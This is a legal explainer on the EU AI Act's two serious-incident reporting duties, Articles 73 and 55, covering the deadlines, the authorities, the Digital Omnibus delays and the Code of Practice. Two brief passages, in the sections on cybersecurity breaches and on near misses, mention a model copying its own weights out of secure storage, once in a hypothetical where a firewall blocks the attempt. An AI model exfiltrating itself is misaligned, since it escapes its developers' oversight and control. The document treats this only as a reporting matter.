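# Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act: Articles 73 and 55

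## What are the two reporting duties, and when do they apply?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the last stage in August 2028. Two provisions require companies to report serious harm caused by their AI to a public authority. Article 73 covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medicine, and most of its reports go to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots and coding agents, and its reports go to the Commission, the EU's executive. Both duties use the same definition of a "serious incident", but they apply to different companies. As of December 2026, only the duty in Article 55 has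 any practical effect.

### Companies, products and authorities

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained component, such as a large language model. A system is the working product, which may contain another company's model.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any provider that places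 systems or models on the EU market, even if it is based elsewhere, such as in the United States or China.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The program that ranks job applications falls under employment. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under that annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads medical scans can qualify because the EU's medical device law is on the list. Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that assessment and must document it, so the provider also decides, at least initially, whether Article 73 covers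 its product.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of system. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which will matter for incidents inside a laboratory. The heavier duties, including Article 55, apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes such capabilities once a model's training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes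 guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can challenge this presumption by trying to show from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its size.

Market surveillance authorities and the AI Office receive the reports. Each Member State has at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market and can order corrections, withdrawals or recalls. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has no separate legal identity, and any mention of it in the Act means the Commission.

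### What makes an incident serious

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- (a) "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health", as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because software misread a scan and the patient suffers for it;
- (b) "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", such as the permanent loss of a power substation that would take years to replace;
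- (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", for example by a hiring tool that shuts out applicants because of their ethnicity;
- (d) "serious harm to property or the environment".

The examples follow the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft that September, but no final version had appeared by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

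An event is a serious incident only if at least one of the four results has actually occurred. In (a), (b) and (d) the result is harm. In (c) it is a breach of law, which can occur before anyone has assessed the damage. A near miss that causes none of these results is outside the definition, even if it could have killed someone. By contrast, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also requires organisations to notify incidents that are merely "capable of causing" severe operational disruption. The OECD, the intergovernmental body whose incident framework the Commission says it wants to align with, uses the separate term "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful, and the AI Act does not require anyone to report these.

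The definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) also covers only incidents involving an AI *system*, yet Article 55 uses the same term in a duty for providers of *models*. The Act has no separate definition of the term for models, so on a literal reading, a model provider has to look for harm that came about through a system containing its model.

The Commission gives four purposes for the duty in Article 73: to alert authorities early to harmful patterns and important risks, to make providers accountable for how their products work, to let authorities take corrective measures in time, and to build public trust through more openness about how high-risk systems operate. The first purpose fits the definition of a serious incident least well. A report presupposes harm or a breach, so the warning is early only for people the same fault has not yet reached. It may still be very useful for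 a hiring tool with thousands of users, but it is much less useful for a failure that does all its damage at once.

### How the two duties differ

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduce the two provisions, which differ on nearly everything except the triggering event.

| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of systemic-risk models |
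| About what | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| To whom | The market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
| Statutory deadline | Immediately after establishing a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, and within 15 days of awareness at the latest; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; no number of days |
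| Date of application | Formally 2 August 2026; no practical effect before 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms collective interests across several Member States. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" and document serious incidents as well as report them, so some of the work begins before they have anything to report.

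One event can trigger both duties. Suppose the company with the hiring tool built it on a systemic-risk model from a large AI developer, and the tool starts rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company would have to report under Article 73 as the system's provider. The developer might also have to report under Article 55 as the model's provider, if the fault lay in the model.

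If the developer had built and sold the hiring tool itself, both reports would go to the AI Office. In 2026 the EU legislature made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems in either category will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which will pass the information to the market surveillance authority in the provider's home Member State.

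### When Article 55 began to apply

Under the amended Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). One exception is Chapter V, on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55 and has applied since 2 August 2025.

The same exception does not cover Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models. That article and the chapter containing the Commission's supervisory powers over these providers applied only from the general date, so the Commission dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. For the year before that, a provider that did not report a serious incident was breaking the law but did not risk a fine under the Act.

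Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. For systemic-risk models released later, the reporting duty has applied from their first day on the market.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 73

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. But technical standards were missing, and many Member States had not set up their authorities. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum could still name only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having formally notified their final choice of single point of contact for the Act. Because of these delays, the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. It entered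 into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Whether Article 73 moved with them is less clear than most summaries suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum writes in its introduction that the Omnibus pushed back "compliance with the obligations for high-risk AI systems", which would naturally include incident reporting. But artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists Article 73 as coming into force on 2 August 2026.

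The second is right on the formal point. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the main obligations of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, on post-market monitoring and market surveillance. No exception in Article 113 mentions it, so the general date applies.

The change of wording also has a side effect that was probably unintended. The original exception for Annex I products, in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), delayed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", which was broad enough to cover Article 73. The new wording is too narrow to cover it. On paper, then, a law that Parliament and the Council passed to give companies more time brought the start of Article 73 forward by a year for Annex I products,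 from August 2027 to August 2026.

Article 73 has no practical effect until December 2027, because it binds only providers of "high-risk AI systems" and no system will legally be high-risk before then. Only Article 6 makes a system high-risk, and the definitions in Article 3 don't include the term. The Omnibus postponed Article 6 along with the rest of Section 1 of Chapter III, except for a paragraph that requires the Commission to write guidelines on classification.

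Article 73 formally applies but currently binds nobody. The provider of a hiring tool owes no report under it today, even if Article 6 merely describes a category and the tool belongs to it before the article applies. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) largely settles this. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the Chapter III start date only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Every hiring tool on sale in December 2026 reached the market before that date. The Commission's own timeline does not mention Article 73, and this conclusion rests on the Act's wording alone. But the wording supports it on two independent grounds, because Article 6 does not apply yet and Article 111(2) does not yet bring these tools under the Act.

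Article 111(2) will also keep many systems out of Article 73 after the new dates have passed. Suppose a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and the tool discriminates against women in 2029. Article 73 requires no report if the design has not changed significantly in between. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so it also covers copies sold years later. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

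Products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, will stay outside Article 73 permanently. The Act leaves the detailed rules for these products to the laws of each sector, and most of its own articles don't apply to them. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must now add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the EU's machinery law, and they have to apply by 2 August 2028.

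## What must the provider of a high-risk system report, to whom and how fast?

Article 73 binds no provider before December 2027, but its text is settled, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged. Its eleven paragraphs, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover when a provider must report, what it must do next and how the authorities must respond. The Act doesn't define many of the key words, and providers have little more than the Commission's draft guidance to help interpret them.

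The public could comment on that draft until 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. There is still no sign of a final version in early December 2026, sixteen months after the legal deadline. The draft is plainly unfinished. Several lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, and a sentence on when providers need to communicate with notified bodies (the organisations that certify products) breaks off after "if".

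### When the clock starts

If an incident occurs in several Member States, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority in each of them. If the provider doesn't know where the incident occurred, the draft guidance says to report to the authority in the Member State where the deployer has its place of business.

A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, suspecting a link is enough. Whether or not anyone has found the cause, the report is due at the latest within 15 days of awareness of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider with a 15-day limit that works out on day three that its software probably caused the harm must report that day.

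Article 73 is less clear about whose awareness starts the clock. It refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becoming aware, but doesn't say when the deployer's awareness counts. It may count only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. On a stricter reading, it also starts the provider's deadline, so a provider with fifteen days to report would have only five left if the deployer waited ten days to tell it. The first reading is fairer, because a provider can't meet a deadline it doesn't know about, but the draft does not settle the point. A careful provider will use its contracts to require deployers to notify it promptly.

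A provider that doesn't have all the facts by the deadline may submit an incomplete report and complete it later. The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports, including a final report that the incident turned out not to be reportable. It also has fields for the software version, the likely cause, the remedial action and whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment. The form ends with a statement that filing it is not an admission that the system failed or caused the harm.

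The form suits some harms better than others. It has a field for the "estimated number of users affected", but the user of a hiring tool is the employer, and the people it harms are applicants. The form also has no box for a widespread infringement, even though the provider must report one within 2 days instead of 15.

### After the report

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the draft, the European Commission applies this rule to any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment, and lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and edited logs as examples to consider.

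AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, objects in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that responding to an incident generally involves such changes. It wants the restriction to cover only those that "may significantly affect" an investigation. This is a reasonable objection to the draft, since Article 73 itself restricts investigations, not repairs. But the burden is small in either case, because the provider has to inform the authorities but not wait for their permission. It can send a message and roll back a faulty update the same afternoon, though it should keep a copy of the faulty version.

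The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation. If the incident infringes fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

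*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) criticises the EU rules for giving no one a mandate to consolidate the reports or share them publicly. The criticism is right about publication, which Article 73 does not require. It is too strong on consolidation, since news of every Article 73 incident should reach the Commission, which also receives the Article 55 reports. It is still unclear what the Commission should do with this information. The draft has only a one-line note on this, which mentions an alert system.

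### What the deployer must do

The deployer will often notice a problem first. Article 26(5), which *The Law of Stop* (2026) reproduces, requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's duties.

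A deployer has 24 hours to report, but only has to pass on what it has seen. A provider has up to 15 days, but has to look for a cause and must report as soon as it finds a likely one. AFME asks why the deployer gets less time, but comparing the deadlines is misleading because the tasks differ. AFME also proposes that a deployer should not have to report if the provider already has. That is sensible, but Article 26(5) has no such exception, and guidance cannot add one.

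The same paragraph also covers some dangers that have not yet caused harm. If a deployer has reason to think a system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. Authorities can learn of some near misses through these warnings.

### How the Commission reads causation and harm

Under the Commission's "but for" test, an incident or malfunction caused the harm if, without it, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have. Indirect causes also count, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified candidates because of their gender and the employer considers only those who remain.

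The draft excludes harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. This will be hard to apply, because most indirect cases involve human error. A doctor who relies on a misread scan has made a mistake, though presumably an expected one. The duty to report will therefore often depend on whether the provider should have foreseen the user's mistake, and the provider is the first to judge that. AFME complains that the draft combines "indirect" with "likely" causation and gives no quantitative criteria for either.

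Serious harm to health has a low threshold. It includes any condition that requires or prolongs hospitalisation, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and a clinically relevant increase in the length of surgery. A psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant life activities.

The threshold for critical infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include contaminated soil or water, and financial or patient records that nobody can reconstruct. On this reading, a nationwide power cut that ends after a day and leaves no lasting damage is not reportable under this point, although any deaths it caused could be. If the provider cannot tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report.

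Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost of the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. This minimum is €15,000 for a €300,000 machine and €20 for a €400 phone, so it excludes very little damage to cheap property. The Commission would also consider cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods and whether repair is possible. For environmental harm, it borrows criteria from other EU laws, such as how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

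### The missing word "serious"

Point (c) of the definition, on fundamental rights, doesn't contain the word "serious", unlike the points on health, infrastructure and property. Read literally, it makes the unlawful rejection of a single job applicant a serious incident.

Under the Commission's draft, an infringement is reportable only if it interferes significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission argues that point (c) should be read narrowly because Article 73 is about serious incidents, and that without a filter, authorities would keep receiving reports that require no action from them.

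The worry about volume is reasonable. BSA (2025), which responded on behalf of software companies, also asked for proportionality in what counts as serious. The textual argument is weaker. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and the Commission is using the name of the term to add a condition to that definition. A footnote in the draft makes this harder to defend. It quotes the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and a *serious* AI incident, and only the latter requires a "serious" breach of rights obligations. The wording of point (c) is closer to the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident.

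A court might still accept that the infringement has to be significant, since the defined term, "serious incident", must mean something. "Large scale" is harder to justify, because nothing in Article 3(49) depends on the number of victims, and one death is enough under point (a). If a facial recognition system led the police to jail one innocent man, the infringement would be grave but not large-scale. The draft is also inconsistent, because one of its examples of indirect causation is a single person who is wrongly refused a loan. AFME noticed the inconsistency and asked for objective criteria, like the 5% floor for property. Until a court or a final text settles the question, a provider that doesn't report a grave but isolated case is relying on a draft.

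### Overlap with other reporting laws

Two paragraphs of Article 73 reduce the duty for providers that already report under other laws. Under Article 73(10), providers of AI in medical devices must report only infringements of fundamental rights, while injuries and deaths fall under medical device law. The misread scan that the Commission uses to illustrate indirect causation would therefore usually not require an Article 73 report of the patient's injury, because software that reads scans is normally a medical device.

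Article 73(9) makes the same reduction for Annex III systems whose providers are subject to EU laws with "equivalent" reporting obligations. The draft applies it to three laws:

- NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification;
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), which requires operators of essential services to notify significant disruptions within 24 hours;
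- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report major IT incidents.

Providers must still report rights infringements in every case. One of the Commission's examples is a system that rations electricity during shortages and systematically cuts off low-income areas.

The draft's passages on critical infrastructure are hard to reconcile. Under paragraphs 17 and 18, an incident reported under NIS2 because it severely disrupted services should also be a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. But under paragraphs 57 to 60, incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure are reportable only if they infringe rights, because NIS2 and CER already cover those sectors. If an AI system controlling a power grid destroyed a substation, the first passage would make this a serious incident, but the second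 would mean that nobody had to report it under Article 73.

Article 73(9) exempts *providers* that are subject to an equivalent law, whereas paragraphs 57 to 60 exempt whole sectors. The electricity company that runs the grid is subject to NIS2, but the software firm that sold it the control system may not be, and if it isn't, Article 73(9) does not exempt it. Paragraph 18 describes this situation, in which the provider learns that a customer has filed a NIS2 report, and it fits the law better than paragraphs 57 to 60 do. The broad exemption would also leave the two-day limit for critical infrastructure with very little to apply to. Another way to remove the contradiction is to read paragraph 18 as concerning the definition and paragraphs 57 to 60 as concerning the duty to report, but that leaves paragraph 18 with little purpose.

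AFME wants to go further than the Commission and also exempt rights infringements that data protection law already covers, on a "report once" principle. The guidance cannot create this exemption, because Article 73(9) expressly keeps those infringements reportable. AFME also correctly points out that the draft at one point mistakenly treats AI systems as if they were financial firms.

Among product laws, only those on medical devices bring this relief. The maker of a lift or a toy with high-risk AI may therefore have to report the same incident under two laws. The Commission also gives machinery as an example, but the Omnibus has since removed it from Article 73.

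### A worked case

A Dutch software company starts selling a new hiring tool in March 2028, late enough for Article 73 to apply. A Dutch supermarket chain uses it in several countries. On Monday 4 September 2028 the chain discovers that, since an update in August, the tool has rejected nearly every woman who applied for a warehouse job. The chain tells the provider the next day.

The case passes even the Commission's narrow test, because the Commission lists a recruitment system that excludes people by gender as an example of a reportable infringement. The deadline then depends on whether the infringement is widespread. Article 3(61) sets out two tests for this, with no "and" or "or" between them. The first is met if the breach has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two Member States other than those where the breach originated or the provider is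 located. (If a deployer commits the breach, the deployer's home country is also excluded.) The second is met if the same operator is committing the same kind of breach in at least three Member States at once.

| Women rejected in | Widespread infringement? | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands only | No | 20 September |
| Netherlands and Belgium | No, it fails both tests | 20 September |
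| Belgium and Germany | Unclear, it meets only the first test | 7 September, to be safe |
| Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and France | Yes, it meets both tests | 7 September |

The deadlines are counted from 5 September, when the provider became aware. If the chain's awareness counts, each deadline falls a day earlier. These are the latest permitted dates. If the provider concludes on 8 September that the update probably caused rejections in the Netherlands alone, it has to report then rather than wait until the 20th.

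New facts can shorten the deadline. Suppose the provider at first knows only of the Dutch rejections and learns of the others on 12 September. The sensible reading is that the two days start then, so the report is due by 14 September. Because the first test includes *likely* harm, a provider that has sent the same faulty update to customers in four countries should probably not wait for evidence from each country.

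Some doubt remains over whether "collective interests" covers a hiring case. The Commission describes these as interests that a group of people shares, which fits equal treatment of female applicants reasonably well. But its examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, none of which resembles hiring.

### Reports to the AI Office

In the four-country case, the provider must report to four national authorities. If it had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it would instead send one report to the AI Office, within the same time limits. Under the amended Article 75, the same applies if another company in the same group developed the model.

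Reports about a system built on a company's own model still go to national authorities if the system relates to an Annex I product, is used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or comes from a police force, a border authority or, in certain cases, a financial institution.

Article 75 requires the AI Office to inform only the authority in the provider's home country, not those where the harm occurred. In the hiring case, the AI Office would inform the Dutch authority, while the Belgian, German and French authorities might depend on the supermarket chain's own notice under Article 26(5).

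### Penalties for not reporting

At EU level, the Article 73 deadlines are certain to be backed by administrative fines only for systems under the AI Office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the deadlines as backed by such fines without making this distinction. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the articles it lists, but it does not list Article 73. For providers under national supervision, the penalty comes from national law. The amended Article 99(1) requires each Member State to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act but lets it choose between fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the penalty for the same missed report could range from a warning to a large fine depending on the country.

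Deployers are at greater risk of the listed fine because Article 26 is on the list. A supermarket chain that tells no one about the rejected women risks that fine, while the tool's provider may not. The provider does risk it if it has no procedure for reporting serious incidents, because Article 17 requires one and Article 16, which is on the list, requires providers to comply with Article 17.

For systems the AI Office supervises, Article 75c extends the fines to breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". So if the Dutch company had built the tool on its own model, it would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover for the missed report itself.

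## What must the provider of a systemic-risk model report?

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It does not specify what a report must contain or when a national authority must also receive it. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 expressly does not cover this duty.

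Two documents from July 2025 fill most of the gaps. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents.

### From systems to models

Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, but Article 55 applies the term to models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) close this gap by reading "model" in place of "system" in the definition. A model malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four listed results is then a serious incident. Courts will probably accept this reading, since Article 55(1)(c) makes little sense otherwise. It also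 changes little in practice, because a model normally causes harm only as part of a system.

In the Commission's view, the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not in Article 3(49). These breaches relate to the model or its physical infrastructure and include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An outsider may steal them, or the model may copy itself out of secure storage (self-exfiltration).

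The Commission's reason is that such breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55: to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to protect the model against attack. That is a good reason to tell the AI Office about them, but a weak argument that they are "serious incidents". Article 3(49) is a closed list of four results, and model theft is not one of them. A stolen model may well cause harm later, but the definition requires a result that has already occurred. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) raises the same doubt about cyberattacks that lead to none of the four results, and notes that the guidelines are not binding.

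The European Commission accepts that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it will base its enforcement on its own reading, so a provider that doesn't report the theft of its model's weights should be ready to defend that choice in court.

### What Commitment 9 requires

People often use a model through another company's product, so the model's developer may be the last to hear that something went wrong. Under Measure 9.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident to the provider or directly to the authorities. The measure refers to direct reporting channels "if available", so it's not clear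 that a provider without one has to create one.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories record and report:

1. when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on how the model was involved;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
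7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first seven items belong in the initial report. The root cause analysis can come later, which is sensible because it is the hardest part. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and note what they don't yet know. They also have to keep records before an incident occurs, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time the provider hears of it.

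The deadlines in Measure 9.3 largely follow Article 73:

| | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category; 15 days for an infringement of fundamental rights |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; other rights infringements | 15 days | 15 days |
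| The deadline runs from | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Updates | No fixed interval | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of resolution |

The five-day category is the main addition. The lack of a category for widespread infringements may be an oversight. If a hiring tool rejects women in four countries because of a fault in the underlying model, the tool's provider must report within two days, while the model's provider has fifteen.

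A developer may read in a newspaper that a user has died after long conversations with a chatbot, and need three weeks to establish that the chatbot ran on its model. Under Article 73 the ten-day reporting period would start when the developer became aware of the death, but under the Code it starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspected causal link is enough to make the death reportable, but it's unclear whether a mere suspicion that the model was involved also starts the ten-day period. A provider that is slow to check its logs could therefore gain time to report.

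Signatories may also miss the deadlines "in exceptional circumstances". The Code doesn't define these, and Article 73 has no such exception. The Act limits both kinds of delay, because it still requires a report without undue delay. A provider that knows on the first day that its model contributed to a death, but waits until the tenth to report it, has met the Code's deadline. It may still have broken the law, because the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

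Suppose a signatory discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its models. Its initial report is due by 6 March. If it files that day, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. "Resolved" means that the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider makes that judgment first, which is difficult when weights are stolen because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

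If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the provider may combine them in one report, but the deadlines for the first incident apply. Under Measure 9.4, the provider keeps its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later.

### Whether a voluntary code can widen the law

The Code is voluntary and cannot change a definition in the Act, which is an EU regulation. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever the chapter uses a term from Article 3, such as "serious incident".

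A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day limit covers only breaches that also lead to one of the four listed results. The limit would still have some effect on this reading, since a provider would have five days instead of fifteen to report a cyberattack that wrecked a factory's machines. But the provider would not have to report stolen weights if none of the four results followed.

The signatories probably agreed to the wider reading. Measure 9.3 lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, without requiring any further harm. The Code's recitals also require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance, which includes the July 2025 guidelines. It is much less certain that the Act requires the same of them.

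The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches its obligations under the Act, up to the same maximum as in Article 99(4). Following the Code is not one of those obligations, but it has two advantages for signatories. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A signatory that ignores the five-day rule risks losing both advantages.

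The Commission may also give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a legal measure that sets out how to apply an existing law. Even that would probably not settle the question, because an implementing act can't amend the law it implements. The secure solution would be for Parliament and the Council to add cybersecurity breaches to the Act.

### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

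In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, so Commitment 9 does not yet apply to them.

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign in 2025 because, as Euronews (2025) reported, it considered the Code a restriction on innovation.

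Article 55(1)(c) also binds these companies if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market. Without the Code, they must show compliance another way. The European Commission expects them to explain their measures to the AI Office, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Code is therefore likely to become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory that reports stolen weights after three weeks has missed no fixed deadline, but it would have to explain why three weeks is not an "undue delay" when its competitors have accepted five days. It could instead argue that the theft was not a serious incident under the Act. A signatory could argue the same, but would first have to explain why it had promised to report such thefts.

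### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Both signatories and non-signatories must send their reports through EU SEND, the platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page prescribes for confidential documents.

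The template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which the law firm act legal would have expected (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The draft form for high-risk systems has such a field. The omission could matter because the AI Office may receive several versions of the same report over many months.

As in the form for high-risk systems, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is justified, because the statement means only that nobody should treat the filing itself as a confession. The AI Office, which also enforces the Act, can still act on the facts in the report. A good root cause analysis lists the safeguards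 that failed, and that list may be the best evidence against the provider.

### Near misses

Under the Code, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the provider does not have to file an incident report. If a later attempt succeeds, the provider's report on that incident should mention the blocked attempt as part of a pattern, but by then the blocked attempt is much less useful as a warning.

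The AI Office can also learn of near misses through the Model Report, which signatories give it before releasing a systemic-risk model. The report sets out the model's risks and explains why they are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, and near misses are among the examples given. They send the AI Office the new version, with a note of what changed and why, within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office should therefore eventually learn of the gravest near misses, but the provider decides which ones are that grave, and the update only has to be ready within "a reasonable amount of time".

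Researchers generally want broader coverage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts near misses as part of incident reporting, which it says is valuable for exposing weaknesses in existing controls. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries' reporting rules partly by whether they explicitly cover near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses adverse event reporting more generally, says reports can reveal dangers regulators had not thought to look for. This argument is particularly strong for the most capable models, whose worst possible failures are rare and very large.

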